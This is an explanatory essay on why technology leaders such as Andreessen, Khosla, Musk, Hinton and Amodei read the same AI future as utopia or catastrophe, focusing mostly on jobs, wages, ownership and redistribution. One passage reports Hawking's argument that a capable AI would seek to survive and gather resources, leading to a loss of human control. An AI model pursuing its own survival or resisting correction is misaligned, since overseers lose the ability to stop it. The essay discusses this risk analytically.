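# Why technology leaders call the same AI future a utopia or a catastrophe

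## Who is arguing, and what they disagree about

The technology leaders in this debate are the founders, company heads, major investors and eminent scientists whose public statements on artificial intelligence (AI) the press widely reports. Many of them expect much the same future: machines that do most of the work people now do for pay, very fast economic growth, and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some call this future a near-utopia, others call it a catastrophe, and a few think it could easily be either. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in February 2024, and expected things to go "really, really great" otherwise.

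### The people and their stakes

Journalists usually sort these people by their conclusions. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), by the news agency AFP, splits them into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), written for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices where others see two sides. Because the dispute is about who will gain from AI, sorting them by how they make their living is more useful.

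Investors in this debate own parts of many young companies and profit when those companies rise in value. The best known is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He and his allies fund political campaigns supporting lawmakers friendly to AI growth. These investors tend to see safety rules as a cost that only large firms can bear. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, is vocal in making that complaint, according to eNCA.

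The heads of AI companies include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Several of them warn about the product they sell, and they grow richer as it succeeds. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quoted an estimate that if the stock market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, the seven co-founders who control it would own about $199 billion in total, and its roughly 5,300 employees would own an average of $62 million each. When Smith wrote, three days after the shares began trading in November 2026, the company was valued at about four fifths of $2 trillion. Critics call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about a product that makes him richer. Accelerationists go further and accuse people who worry about AI of giving cover to companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

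Chip makers have a different interest. Jensen Huang's Nvidia supplies the chips for the AI boom, so its sales depend less on which AI company wins than on whether they all keep building. According to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity, which Huang calls nonsense. Robot makers gain if machines take over physical work as well as office work. Elon Musk belongs to nearly every group. He founded the AI company xAI, runs Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots, and invested early in other people's AI firms. His fortune grew by $310 billion in 2026, thanks to the AI boom and the merger of xAI with his rocket company SpaceX, according to Interia Biznes' *Wielki biznes na sztucznej inteligencji. Fortuny rosną w zawrotnym tempie* (2026).

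Scientists have reputations at stake, and often salaries. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work that underlies today's AI systems. Hinton, who worked at Google for about ten years, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, now warn of disaster. LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, has for years dismissed their warnings as overblown.

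### From the first warnings to June 2023

The public dispute took shape in 2014. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and several other scientists warned, in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In August Musk speculated on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that two months later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, compared building it to "summoning the demon", and asked for international regulation. Musk already owned part of Vicarious, an AI company, when he gave these warnings, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*.

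Hawking explained the danger more fully that December in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said a machine that matched human intelligence could redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, replied that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time" and that AI would probably do good, though he too admitted that nobody could know.

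The people in this argument came close to agreeing in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gathered signatures for an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories thought the potential benefits huge, with an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable", and recommended research on making AI systems do what people want. Hawking, Musk, Hinton, LeCun, Hassabis and Huang all signed. Musk also gave the institute $10 million for such research (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). The signatures don't prove that these people once shared a view of the danger, because signing a call for more research committed them to nothing.

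OpenAI's backers, including Musk, founded it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would end up controlling AI. According to eNCA, they structured it so that researchers rather than investors would have the final say over how AI was used.

The argument reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It drew over 30,000 signatures (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary*), including Musk's. Altman did not sign and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

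On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as did Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and Bill Gates. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

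Fortune (2023) reported that the new statement attracted people who had not signed the earlier one because it dropped the contentious call for a pause. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to open up discussion and show experts how many others shared their worry. Many people later read too much into the signatures. By signing, people ranked a risk high, but they did not endorse any estimate of its probability or agree to slow down. The sentence they signed does not mention jobs, wages or wealth. Someone could sign it while working on a larger model and expecting that model to make the world rich.

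The best-known rejoinder came a week later, on 6 June, when Marc Andreessen published an essay of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023) on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). In the essay, he called AI quite possibly the best thing civilization has ever created. He attributed the range of forecasts, "from near utopia to horrifying dystopia", to moral panic, encouraged by people who earn their living from it.

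### From "how powerful?" to "who gains, and who decides?"

Both sides assumed that AI would be enormously powerful, though in 2023 a reader could still doubt that it would matter much. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, pointed out that this assumption flattered them by making their own work seem all-important.

That doubt is much harder to hold now. As of December 2026, the leading AI systems can complete, largely on their own, programming tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and more than a billion people use AI.

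The dispute has moved on to control and money. In September 2026, several company heads called for a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects tech leaders' positions, most of which concern who should decide. None of the leaders bases his case on AI being weak. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the AI companies with "employee-like access", and wants governments to coordinate the pace. Altman supports slower progress but not a stop. Hassabis proposes a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Musk backs a slowdown but doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge a model, and would rather have competitors test one another's models. Zuckerberg says each company should make its own technology safe, while Huang says "market forces" are already enough. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, objects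 to leaving control with "a handful of entities".

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, described the debate as a contest over control, accountability and the distribution of resources. Its advice to look for the interests behind each position is sensible, though people with a stake in the outcome can still be right.

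### Three questions inside "a good outcome"

A technology leader who says that AI will turn out well or badly may be answering any of three questions: what will happen, who will benefit and who will be harmed, or how we should value the result. People who argue about "the outcome" often answer different questions without noticing.

The dispute over extinction is mostly about what will happen, more than about values, since neither Hawking nor Andreessen wants humanity to die out. In answers to readers' questions, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Hawking said the risk lies in AI's competence, not malice. A very capable system would probably try to survive and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal, and people would lose out if its goals differed from theirs. This is one route to loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems.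 Andreessen denies that AI will have goals of its own.

Hawking gave a different answer when a reader asked about unemployment. He wrote that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome depends on how the wealth is distributed. Everyone can live in "luxurious leisure" if it is shared, or most people can end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners lobby successfully against sharing it. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome. In a later speech, *LCFI Launch*, he listed "new ways for the few to oppress the many" among the dangers of AI, along with autonomous weapons.

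In arguments about distribution, labour share means the part of national income that people receive as pay for work, and capital income means what people receive from owning things such as companies, shares, land, machines or computing power. If a country has a national income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, its labour share is 60 percent. If AI then doubles national income to 200, with workers' pay rising to 80 and capital income to 120, workers earn a third more but the labour share falls to 40 percent. An optimist will cite the rise in pay and a pessimist the fall in labour share, and both will be correct.

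Real economies can move the same way. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) cites a study of customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. That narrows the gap between workers. Leigh still thinks AI could make society more unequal, because automation raises the return on wealth and a few companies own the most advanced models.

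Redistribution means moving income or ownership from some people to others through taxes, payments or public funds. One form is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Suppose the imaginary country taxes its owners 30 of their 120 and divides the money equally among everyone. The labour share stays at 40 percent, because nobody earned the payment by working, but most people are better off. A falling labour share therefore hurts workers only if they receive no other income, and whether they do depends largely on politics. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who signed both the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement, made a similar point to the Pew Research Center in 2018. Axios' *The AI crossroads* quotes him as saying that the right question is "What will we choose to do?"

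People also disagree about how to value the result. Bristow and colleagues studied a related dispute between researchers who fear uncontrollable AI and researchers who work on harms such as discrimination. They found that the two groups disagree about how likely runaway AI is and, independently, about values. Better forecasts would not resolve the disagreement about values, because the first group mainly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second gives priority to those who are worst off now.

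The same kind of disagreement can arise over work. Two people might both expect that by 2045 machines will do nearly every job, a few thousand families will own the machines, and everyone else will receive a basic income large enough for a comfortable life. One calls this the best society in history because nobody is poor and nobody has to work. The other calls it a disaster because most people live on an allowance from owners they cannot influence and no longer do anything that others need. If the second person's objection is really a fear that the owners will one day stop paying, the two disagree about a forecast, and evidence about how long such payments last could bring them closer. That evidence would not help if the second person would object even to payments certain to continue forever.

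## The optimists' case: markets will spread the gains, or work will become optional

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla have both argued at length that AI will make nearly everyone better off, but they disagree about what it will do to work. Andreessen expects AI to create more jobs at higher wages, and competition to make companies pass the gains on to customers. Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first institutional investor, expects AI to eliminate most jobs, and relies on voters to make governments share the proceeds. If Khosla is right about jobs, most people will lose the wages on which much of Andreessen's argument depends.

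### Andreessen: work never runs out

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that AI will improve people's lives by adding to the intelligence they can draw on. He calls it the best-supported finding in social science that smarter people do better at almost everything, including school, work, health, parenting and satisfaction with life. He also estimates that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He expects AI to improve all the same outcomes, giving every child an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist a tireless collaborator, and every head of a company or government an adviser.

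Andreessen's step from "smarter people do better" to "everyone will do better with AI" is weaker than it looks, because some benefits of intelligence come from being cleverer than other people. If twenty applicants for one job all get an equally good AI coach, nineteen will still be rejected. His argument is stronger for scientific discoveries, since a new medicine helps patients no matter who found it. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen lists only the successes of human intelligence and leaves out the weapons.

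Andreessen argues that people who fear mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so people lose any work that machines take on. In his account, technology makes goods cheaper to produce, prices fall, and customers spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to make.

Suppose a town has ten bakers and spends $1,000 a week on bread. Better ovens let five bakers make the same amount, and the price halves. The townspeople now have $500 a week to spend on something else, perhaps restaurant meals. The restaurants hire the other five bakers, so the town has as much bread as before and more restaurant meals.

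Andreessen also expects wages to rise, because employers pay according to marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds. A worker with better tools adds more, and an employer who refuses to pay for that will lose the worker to a rival. He recalls two earlier scares, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and points out that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

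All of this depends on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at some of the new work. The bakers found jobs because the ovens could not run a restaurant. The argument about wages depends on the same condition. If a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 workers with robots and ships as much as before, its output per worker rises tenfold. But if another robot costs less than another worker, hiring one more person adds almost nothing, and by Andreessen's own rule that added output sets the wage.

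The condition fails if AI becomes able to do nearly every task people are paid for, including newly created ones. People who fear this can agree that there is no fixed amount of work and still expect machines to do all of it.

Andreessen considers what would happen if AI replaced all existing human labour. He writes that productivity would grow faster than ever before, prices would drop to almost nothing, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would set up new industries and employ "as many people and AI as they could". If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat, with jobs and wages growing each time, in a "straight spiral up to a material utopia". He does not explain why the entrepreneurs would hire people when AI, by assumption, could do all the old jobs and then takes over the new ones as well. People might keep some work if computing power were scarce, because its owners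 would save it for the most valuable tasks. Even then, no employer would pay a person more than it cost to have AI do the same work.

Andreessen may not have meant the spiral as a forecast. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the essay came out, he sided with people who distrust every sweeping vision of the future, utopian or apocalyptic. He said he expected the benefits to arrive a step at a time, and he liked the phrase "slouching towards utopia", the title of a book by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The interviewer pointed out that Andreessen seemed willing to believe in drastic change so long as it was good. The most charitable reading is that he expects something like the town with the bakers, and describes the spiral to show that even the future his opponents fear would turn out well.

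Andreessen ends his economic case with inequality, arguing that customers will capture most of the value of AI. He disputes Karl Marx's claim that the owners of machines would take all the wealth. Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, and that the largest market is all eight billion people on Earth. His example is Tesla. In 2006 Elon Musk published a plan to build an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and use that money to build an even cheaper one. Musk followed the plan and became the richest man in the world. Andreessen says greed is why Microsoft and Google were already giving the public free access to advanced chatbots by 2023.

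Economists call this gain to customers consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Somebody who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it free is $50 a month better off. Consumer surplus can be enormous even when very few people own the companies, as at Tesla, where a great many people have the car and one man has the largest fortune. Andreessen's example is a good answer to the fear that the owners will keep AI to themselves, but not to the fear that they will own nearly everything. He blames today's inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says governments keep new technology out.

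### What Andreessen and his partners have said since

In March 2023, three months before the essay, Andreessen defended the same conclusion about jobs on almost opposite grounds. Fortune (2023) reported that he wrote AI could not raise overall unemployment "even if the Luddite arguments are right this time", because regulation already made AI illegal across most of the economy. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century.) In health care, education, construction and government, he said, productivity hardly grows and prices rise fast. He predicted a world in which a wall-sized television costs $100 and a college degree costs $1 million. People in that world keep their jobs because regulation keeps AI out of their industries, and they pay more every year for some of the things they most need.

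In July he said that if AI did replace human labour, the American economy could grow by 100 percent a year and collapsing prices would give consumers a "cornucopia" of spending power, according to Fortune (2023). He still expected lawyers to slow this down.

In his 2023 essay Andreessen argued that full automation would push wages up, but by early 2025 his case no longer depended on that. Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, quotes a post in which Andreessen declared that a world where AI makes wages crash is "logically, necessarily" one where productivity soars, prices fall to near zero and people get everything they need and want "for pennies". In the post, only low prices make people well off. The blogger aaronmclin (2025), in *Penniless*, quoted it on 2 February and called it the sort of techno-utopianism that makes people suspicious. Andreessen described what would follow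 from a wage crash and did not predict one, so Landymore reads too much into the post when he takes it to mean that AI must first crash wages to bring about utopia.

In 2026 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, went back to arguing that no such crash is coming. In a May essay, David George, a partner at the firm, called the AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" and argued that the idea rests on the lump of labour fallacy, according to Fortune (2026). Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, had argued earlier in the year that AI has been advancing since at least 2012, when the ImageNet image collection changed computer vision, and that the catastrophe for jobs has not arrived. This is weak evidence, because for most of those years AI could label a photograph but could not write a working program, so nobody could have used it to replace many office workers.

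Anish Acharya, who invests in consumer products for the firm, gave a better reason in September. According to 华尔街见闻's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, he thinks that AI can automate the climb up a hill but cannot decide where the next hill is. As execution gets easier, ambition and judgment become the scarce resources. He considers fears of a "permanent underclass" overestimated, and notes that demand for programmers and radiologists has not vanished as people expected and that many companies still compete at every level of the AI market. If Acharya is right, AI is not a general substitute for labour and the bakers will find work again. But his argument holds only as long as judgment stays hard to automate, and he does not say how many people can earn a living by deciding what to pursue.

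Jensen Huang of Nvidia is similarly confident that "market forces" are enough, though he said so in a dispute over who should control AI, not over pay.

### Who buys the goods if few people earn wages?

Andreessen's mass market needs customers with money, and most people get their money from work. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, built a scenario around this problem in which, by 2028, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Citrini's explanation was that "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". The essay drew over 85 million views, and the Dow Jones share index fell more than 800 points on the Monday after it circulated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*).

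The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that demand for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, and that leaps in productivity have historically raised output and real incomes. Neither side can settle much of the dispute with its numbers. Citrini invented its figures for a thought exercise. Citadel's figure shows that AI had not become a general substitute for labour by early 2026, but the crash in Citrini's scenario comes two years later.

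One answer to Citrini, found in Andreessen's post about pennies, is that people won't need much income if everything costs almost nothing. Whether that works depends on how far prices fall compared with pay. If a product sells for $100, $60 might pay for labour and $40 for materials, energy, land, machines and profit. AI then learns to do the work for a twentieth of the cost, and the pay of workers who compete with it falls by 95 percent. The labour now costs $3, so the product sells for $43 if nothing else changes. Pay has fallen to 5 percent of its old level but the price only to 43 percent, so a worker can buy about 12 percent as much as before.

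For the worker to break even, the other $40 must also shrink by 95 percent. That would take extremely cheap energy and materials, and enough competition to eliminate nearly all the profit. Khosla expects AI to discover new deposits of copper and lithium and to help make fusion power work, but the cost of land would be harder to reduce.

In Andreessen's extreme case, where goods cost pennies, people with savings, a pension or a government payment could live very well, but people with no income or savings could not buy anything. The argument that markets will spread the gains therefore depends on either redistribution or widespread ownership, and Andreessen calls for neither when he answers Marx.

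### Khosla: most jobs will go, and he is glad

Unlike Andreessen, Vinod Khosla does not assume that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technological revolutions did. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), an essay on the website of his investment firm, Khosla Ventures, he writes that inventions such as the microprocessor gave the human brain better tools, whereas AI multiplies the brain itself and may surpass it. Retraining will help less than it used to, he argues, if AI can do the new job too. He also expects the change to come faster than the shift out of farming, which employed more than 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and 4 percent three generations later, in 1970.

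Khosla also doubts that cheaper goods always bring enough new demand. American doctors earn roughly $350 billion a year in total. If AI cut the cost of medical expertise by 90 percent, patients would have to use ten times as much to keep total spending level. They might want more preventive and mental health care, but they won't need more broken legs treated, and a company won't order ten times as many audits. Andreessen could reply that patients would spend the savings on other things, as the townspeople did when bread got cheaper. That reply holds until AI can produce those other things too, as Khosla expects it will.

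Khosla's main forecast is that within 25 years AI will be able to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, or 64 percent of all work if every job involves the same amount. He has since brought the date forward by as much as two decades. Lichtenberg reports that in March 2026 Khosla said that from about 2030 AI would be capable of doing "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", which makes sense only if he meant 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs.

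In the essay, he expects that for the next decade a typical professional will oversee four or five AI "interns" and produce two to five times as much. Later, he expects AI to do most of the work alone. He expects robots to follow software by five to ten years, and guesses that there could be a million two-legged robots in ten years and a billion in 25. He adds that a society may not let machines do every job they can do, and that countries will choose differently.

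Khosla welcomes the loss of most jobs because he regards many of them as "servitude". His examples are a worker who mounts the same wheel on cars for 30 years, a farmhand in 100-degree heat, and an investment banker who spends 16 hours a day on spreadsheets. He imagines a three-day working week in 10 to 20 years, and later a society in which people work only if they want to. He complains that the pessimists are too privileged to know what such jobs are like.

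He thinks the poorer half of the world has the most to gain. Software can copy expertise at almost no cost, so every child could have a tutor and everyone could have a doctor at any hour. A village in India might offer him better care than a family doctor at Stanford, because established interests in America would hold AI back. He cites a finding in the medical journal The Lancet that better primary care could prevent 63 percent of child deaths in the worst-affected countries, or about six million a year. The finding was two decades old when he cited it, and far fewer children die now, but diseases that medicine can prevent still kill very large numbers of children. An AI doctor could help with many of these diseases, for instance by recognising pneumonia through a phone, but someone would still have to supply the antibiotics.

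### How Khosla would share the gains

Khosla does not trust markets to spread the gains and thinks governments would have to intervene. He writes that capitalism, left to its usual adjustments, will probably bring both abundance and wider inequality, because labour will lose value compared with capital, ideas and machines. If economic growth rose from 2 to 5 percent a year, he argues, governments could afford "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund. These would be public wealth funds, which are state-run investment funds that give every citizen a stake in the returns. He also thinks a universal basic income, which looks impractical today, would become affordable.

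Khosla estimates that 50 years of 5 percent annual growth would bring output per person to about $1 million. That is roughly right for the United States, where output per person was about $85,000 when he wrote. Growth at that rate would multiply it by eleven and a half, while 2 percent growth would not triple it. Because an average can rise this much while most people gain nothing, Khosla wants governments to make sure that median income, the income of the person in the middle, rises too.

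By March 2026 Khosla had a tax plan, which Lichtenberg describes. From 2030 the United States would stop taxing the income of anyone who makes under $100,000 a year, about 123 million people. To replace the revenue, it would tax capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, at the same rate as ordinary income. Khosla also suggested a national wealth fund, taxes on robots and AI, a basic income and nearly free public services.

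The income tax cut would help only people who still have wages, and Khosla expects most of the $15 trillion that Americans earn from work to "go away". In the long run, his plan therefore depends on the fund, the basic income and the free services.

He thinks these will be cheap, because by 2040 an income of $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 buys today. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 trillion, less than the federal government already collects in taxes. But if prices fall to a tenth of today's level, companies will take in fewer dollars for the same goods, and the government will have fewer dollars to tax. The important question is what share of the country's output goes to people who own no machines, and falling prices do not determine that share.

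Khosla assumes that the West will keep building AI as fast as it can. He concedes that AI could escape human control, and he wants more public money for safety research and, after proper testing, mandatory off switches. But he compares this danger to an asteroid strike or a pandemic, and calls falling behind China by far the largest danger. He argues that the country that leads in AI will be able to offer the world free doctors and tutors, and will spread its political values along with them. He dismisses international treaties because nobody could verify how a country uses AI. Andreessen also calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

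Khosla also uses China to answer people who distrust the heads of AI companies. He would rather these executives held power than President Xi Jinping, because they depend on customers, boards and shareholders. He adds that no technology chief executive is likely to own close to a controlling interest, but Mark Zuckerberg already held a majority of the votes at Meta when Khosla wrote this. Even if American executives are better than Xi, that is no reason to expect them to share the gains from AI.

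### Musk: no need for money by 2036

Elon Musk promises more than either investor and gives less detail about how it would happen. He has spoken of a "universal high income" since at least his 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He means that everyone would have a high standard of living, through payments or abundant goods and services, rather than just the minimum that a basic income would guarantee.

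In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money would not matter. He reasoned that people want money for goods and services, so it loses its purpose once machines make more of both than anyone could consume. Months earlier, he had said on a podcast that money "disappears as a concept" when machines can meet all human needs without wages as "a database for labor allocation" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

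A world without jobs would not need wages to steer people into work, but money also determines who gets scarce things. Robots can build any number of refrigerators, but they can't give everyone a house on the same beach. They also need electricity and chips, and as long as these are limited, someone has to decide whose orders the robots carry out first. Money would stop mattering by 2036 only if scarce things became plentiful or some authority handed them out for free.

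Musk also predicted that deflation, a general fall in prices, would be the main economic problem of the era. This can't be true at the same time as his prediction that money will become irrelevant. When prices fall, each dollar is worth more, so fixed debts become harder to repay, but deflation can hurt people only while money still matters. Prices could fall for some years before money becomes irrelevant, but Musk allows only ten years for both to happen.

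Khosla replied on X that he would "modify" the prediction. He wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Musk assumes that if machines can produce plenty, people will have plenty. Andreessen relies on competition between sellers to spread the goods, and Khosla relies on governments. In his reported remarks on money, Musk doesn't say who would do it.

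Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* that Musk, sitting beside President Trump at a White House event on AI on 29 September 2026, said the most likely outcome was an age of abundance with a universal high income. Musk said robots and superintelligence could give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present had, including himself.

Musk sounded more like Andreessen on work. "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," Gulf News quotes him as saying. He recalled the buildings once full of human "computers", who did calculations for banks and scientists before machines took over. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, likewise reports that he expected jobs to evolve, not disappear. A Gulf News subheading claims that Musk thinks AI will "boost demand for human labour", but the remarks it quotes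 do not go that far, and the article reports only that demand could remain strong during the transition.

Musk's statements about jobs and money are consistent if he means that jobs will change for some years and that later nobody will need one. But what happened to the human computers doesn't show what would happen in that later period. They could find other work because the machines that replaced them did little besides arithmetic, whereas the abundance Musk describes requires machines that can do nearly everything. Their example may reassure someone who will retire in 2030, but it gives no reason to expect that a child now starting school will have a paid job.

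### Would voters still have any power?

Khosla relies on politics, so his argument is only as strong as voters' power over governments and owners. In the past, besides voting, ordinary people could strike, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A general substitute for labour would remove most of this bargaining power and leave them with the vote. Hawking feared that the machines' owners would then lobby successfully against sharing the wealth.

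Khosla answers that Western capitalism exists "by permission of democracy". If 80 percent of the population gets left behind, he said in March 2026, "they will revoke capitalism". In the essay, he adds that the rich have a reason to share because extreme inequality leads to unrest, and that abundance will make people more generous because sharing creates a safer society.

His appeal to the vote assumes that voters make up their own minds. Khosla himself worries that Chinese bots could influence Western voters one by one in private conversations, and a rich owner at home could use the same method. He hopes that many competing AI systems, some of them working for ordinary consumers, would prevent this. The threat of unrest is also weaker if machines can do the work of the police. He offers no evidence that people become more generous as they grow richer.

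Khosla himself gives an example that weakens his case. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, cheap imports cost many American factory workers their jobs, and he complains that the government did little to retrain or support them. (He puts the loss at tens of millions of jobs, which cannot be right, since American manufacturing has never employed 20 million people at once.) These workers could vote, and they lived in a rich democracy whose consumers were gaining from the cheap goods, but they still got little help. In Khosla's favour, they were a minority that other voters could ignore. If AI puts most of the population out of work, those people will be able to win elections on their own if they vote together.

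If voters lose bargaining power as they lose work, they would do better to secure their share of the gains early, while employers still need them. In 2024 Khosla advised against drastic national measures and recommended small changes over the next decade, because nobody could predict the timing. By March 2026 he wanted a new tax system to start in 2030, and he described the Trump administration as "very poor about taking care of the people who need taking care of".

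## The view that AI will enrich owners and leave most people poorer

Like Vinod Khosla, Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to eliminate many jobs, but he thinks the rich will keep the proceeds. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits, which would make a few people much richer and most people poorer. "That's not AI's fault ..." he said (Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*).

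Hinton went further on Bloomberg TV that October. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were about to raise their combined capital spending from $360 billion a year to $420 billion, and the interviewer asked whether such investments could pay off without destroying jobs. "I believe that it can't," Hinton replied (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). He thought the obvious way to make money, apart from charging fees for chatbots, was to replace workers with something cheaper.

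The claim that AI will enrich owners and leave most people poorer is too strong. If AI makes an engineer who earns $150,000 a year a third more productive, her employer might pay up to $50,000 a year for it and keep her. But the employer would pay up to $150,000 a year for an AI that did her whole job, so investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI have good reason to aim to replace workers.

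Hinton makes an exception for health care. He said that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price, because patients always want more. Khosla is more optimistic about AI in general, but he uses doctors to argue that demand will not keep up with efficiency, so he expects less work for them than Hinton does.

When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hinton whether he would go back and stop AI, he said he did not know, because it could do "tremendous good" in health care and education. He said the problem lies in how we organise society. He also fears that AI could wipe out humanity, but his argument about the rich would hold even if AI always obeyed its owners. He is less certain than he sounds. In the same Financial Times interview, he said that people who say what is going to happen "are just being silly".

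He dismisses a universal basic income because it "won't deal with human dignity", meaning the sense of worth people get from having a job. A large enough payment would prevent the poverty he predicts, but it would not replace that sense of worth. The same objection applies to Khosla's wealth fund and Musk's universal high income.

### How workers would lose their bargaining power

An insurer that pays a claims handler $40 an hour has no reason to pay her more than $15 once AI can do her job with $15 worth of computing power an hour. If AI is a general substitute for labour, her pay in any other job is also limited to the cost of the computing power needed to do that job. The other $25 an hour she used to earn goes to the insurer's shareholders, its customers or the owners of the computers.

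She also loses the power to strike. A strike works when a stoppage costs the employer more than a pay rise would. If the claims handlers walk out over a cut from $40 to $15, the insurer can switch on the AI and lose nothing.

For now, owners also need workers' savings, which help pay for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point where income from machines and AI generates enough saving to finance further automation without workers' savings. An investor who expects wages to shrink would start relying less on workers' savings while those savings were still useful. Workers could still be well paid after breakaway if AI made their own work more valuable, but they would have lost another source of influence.

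### Would pay fall, or only workers' share?

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, examines the consequences of a ceiling on wages in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). He assumes that AI will be able to do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which an economy needs more and more of as it grows, from "supplementary" work, such as live performance. Under these assumptions, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing power would cost.

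Once that happens, people's work adds to what computers produce but is no longer necessary for it. Suppose computers produce 100 units of output and people produce 50, so that workers receive a third of the total. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, computers produce 10,000 units and people still produce 50. Workers' pay stays the same, but their share of the total falls to about half a percent. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in that world "we would not be missed".

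By his estimates, a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Most of the change would therefore be still to come, unless AI can do people's work with far less computation than a brain uses.

Restrepo agrees with Hinton that most income will go to owners, but disagrees that most people will get poorer. He argues that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AI level. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages.

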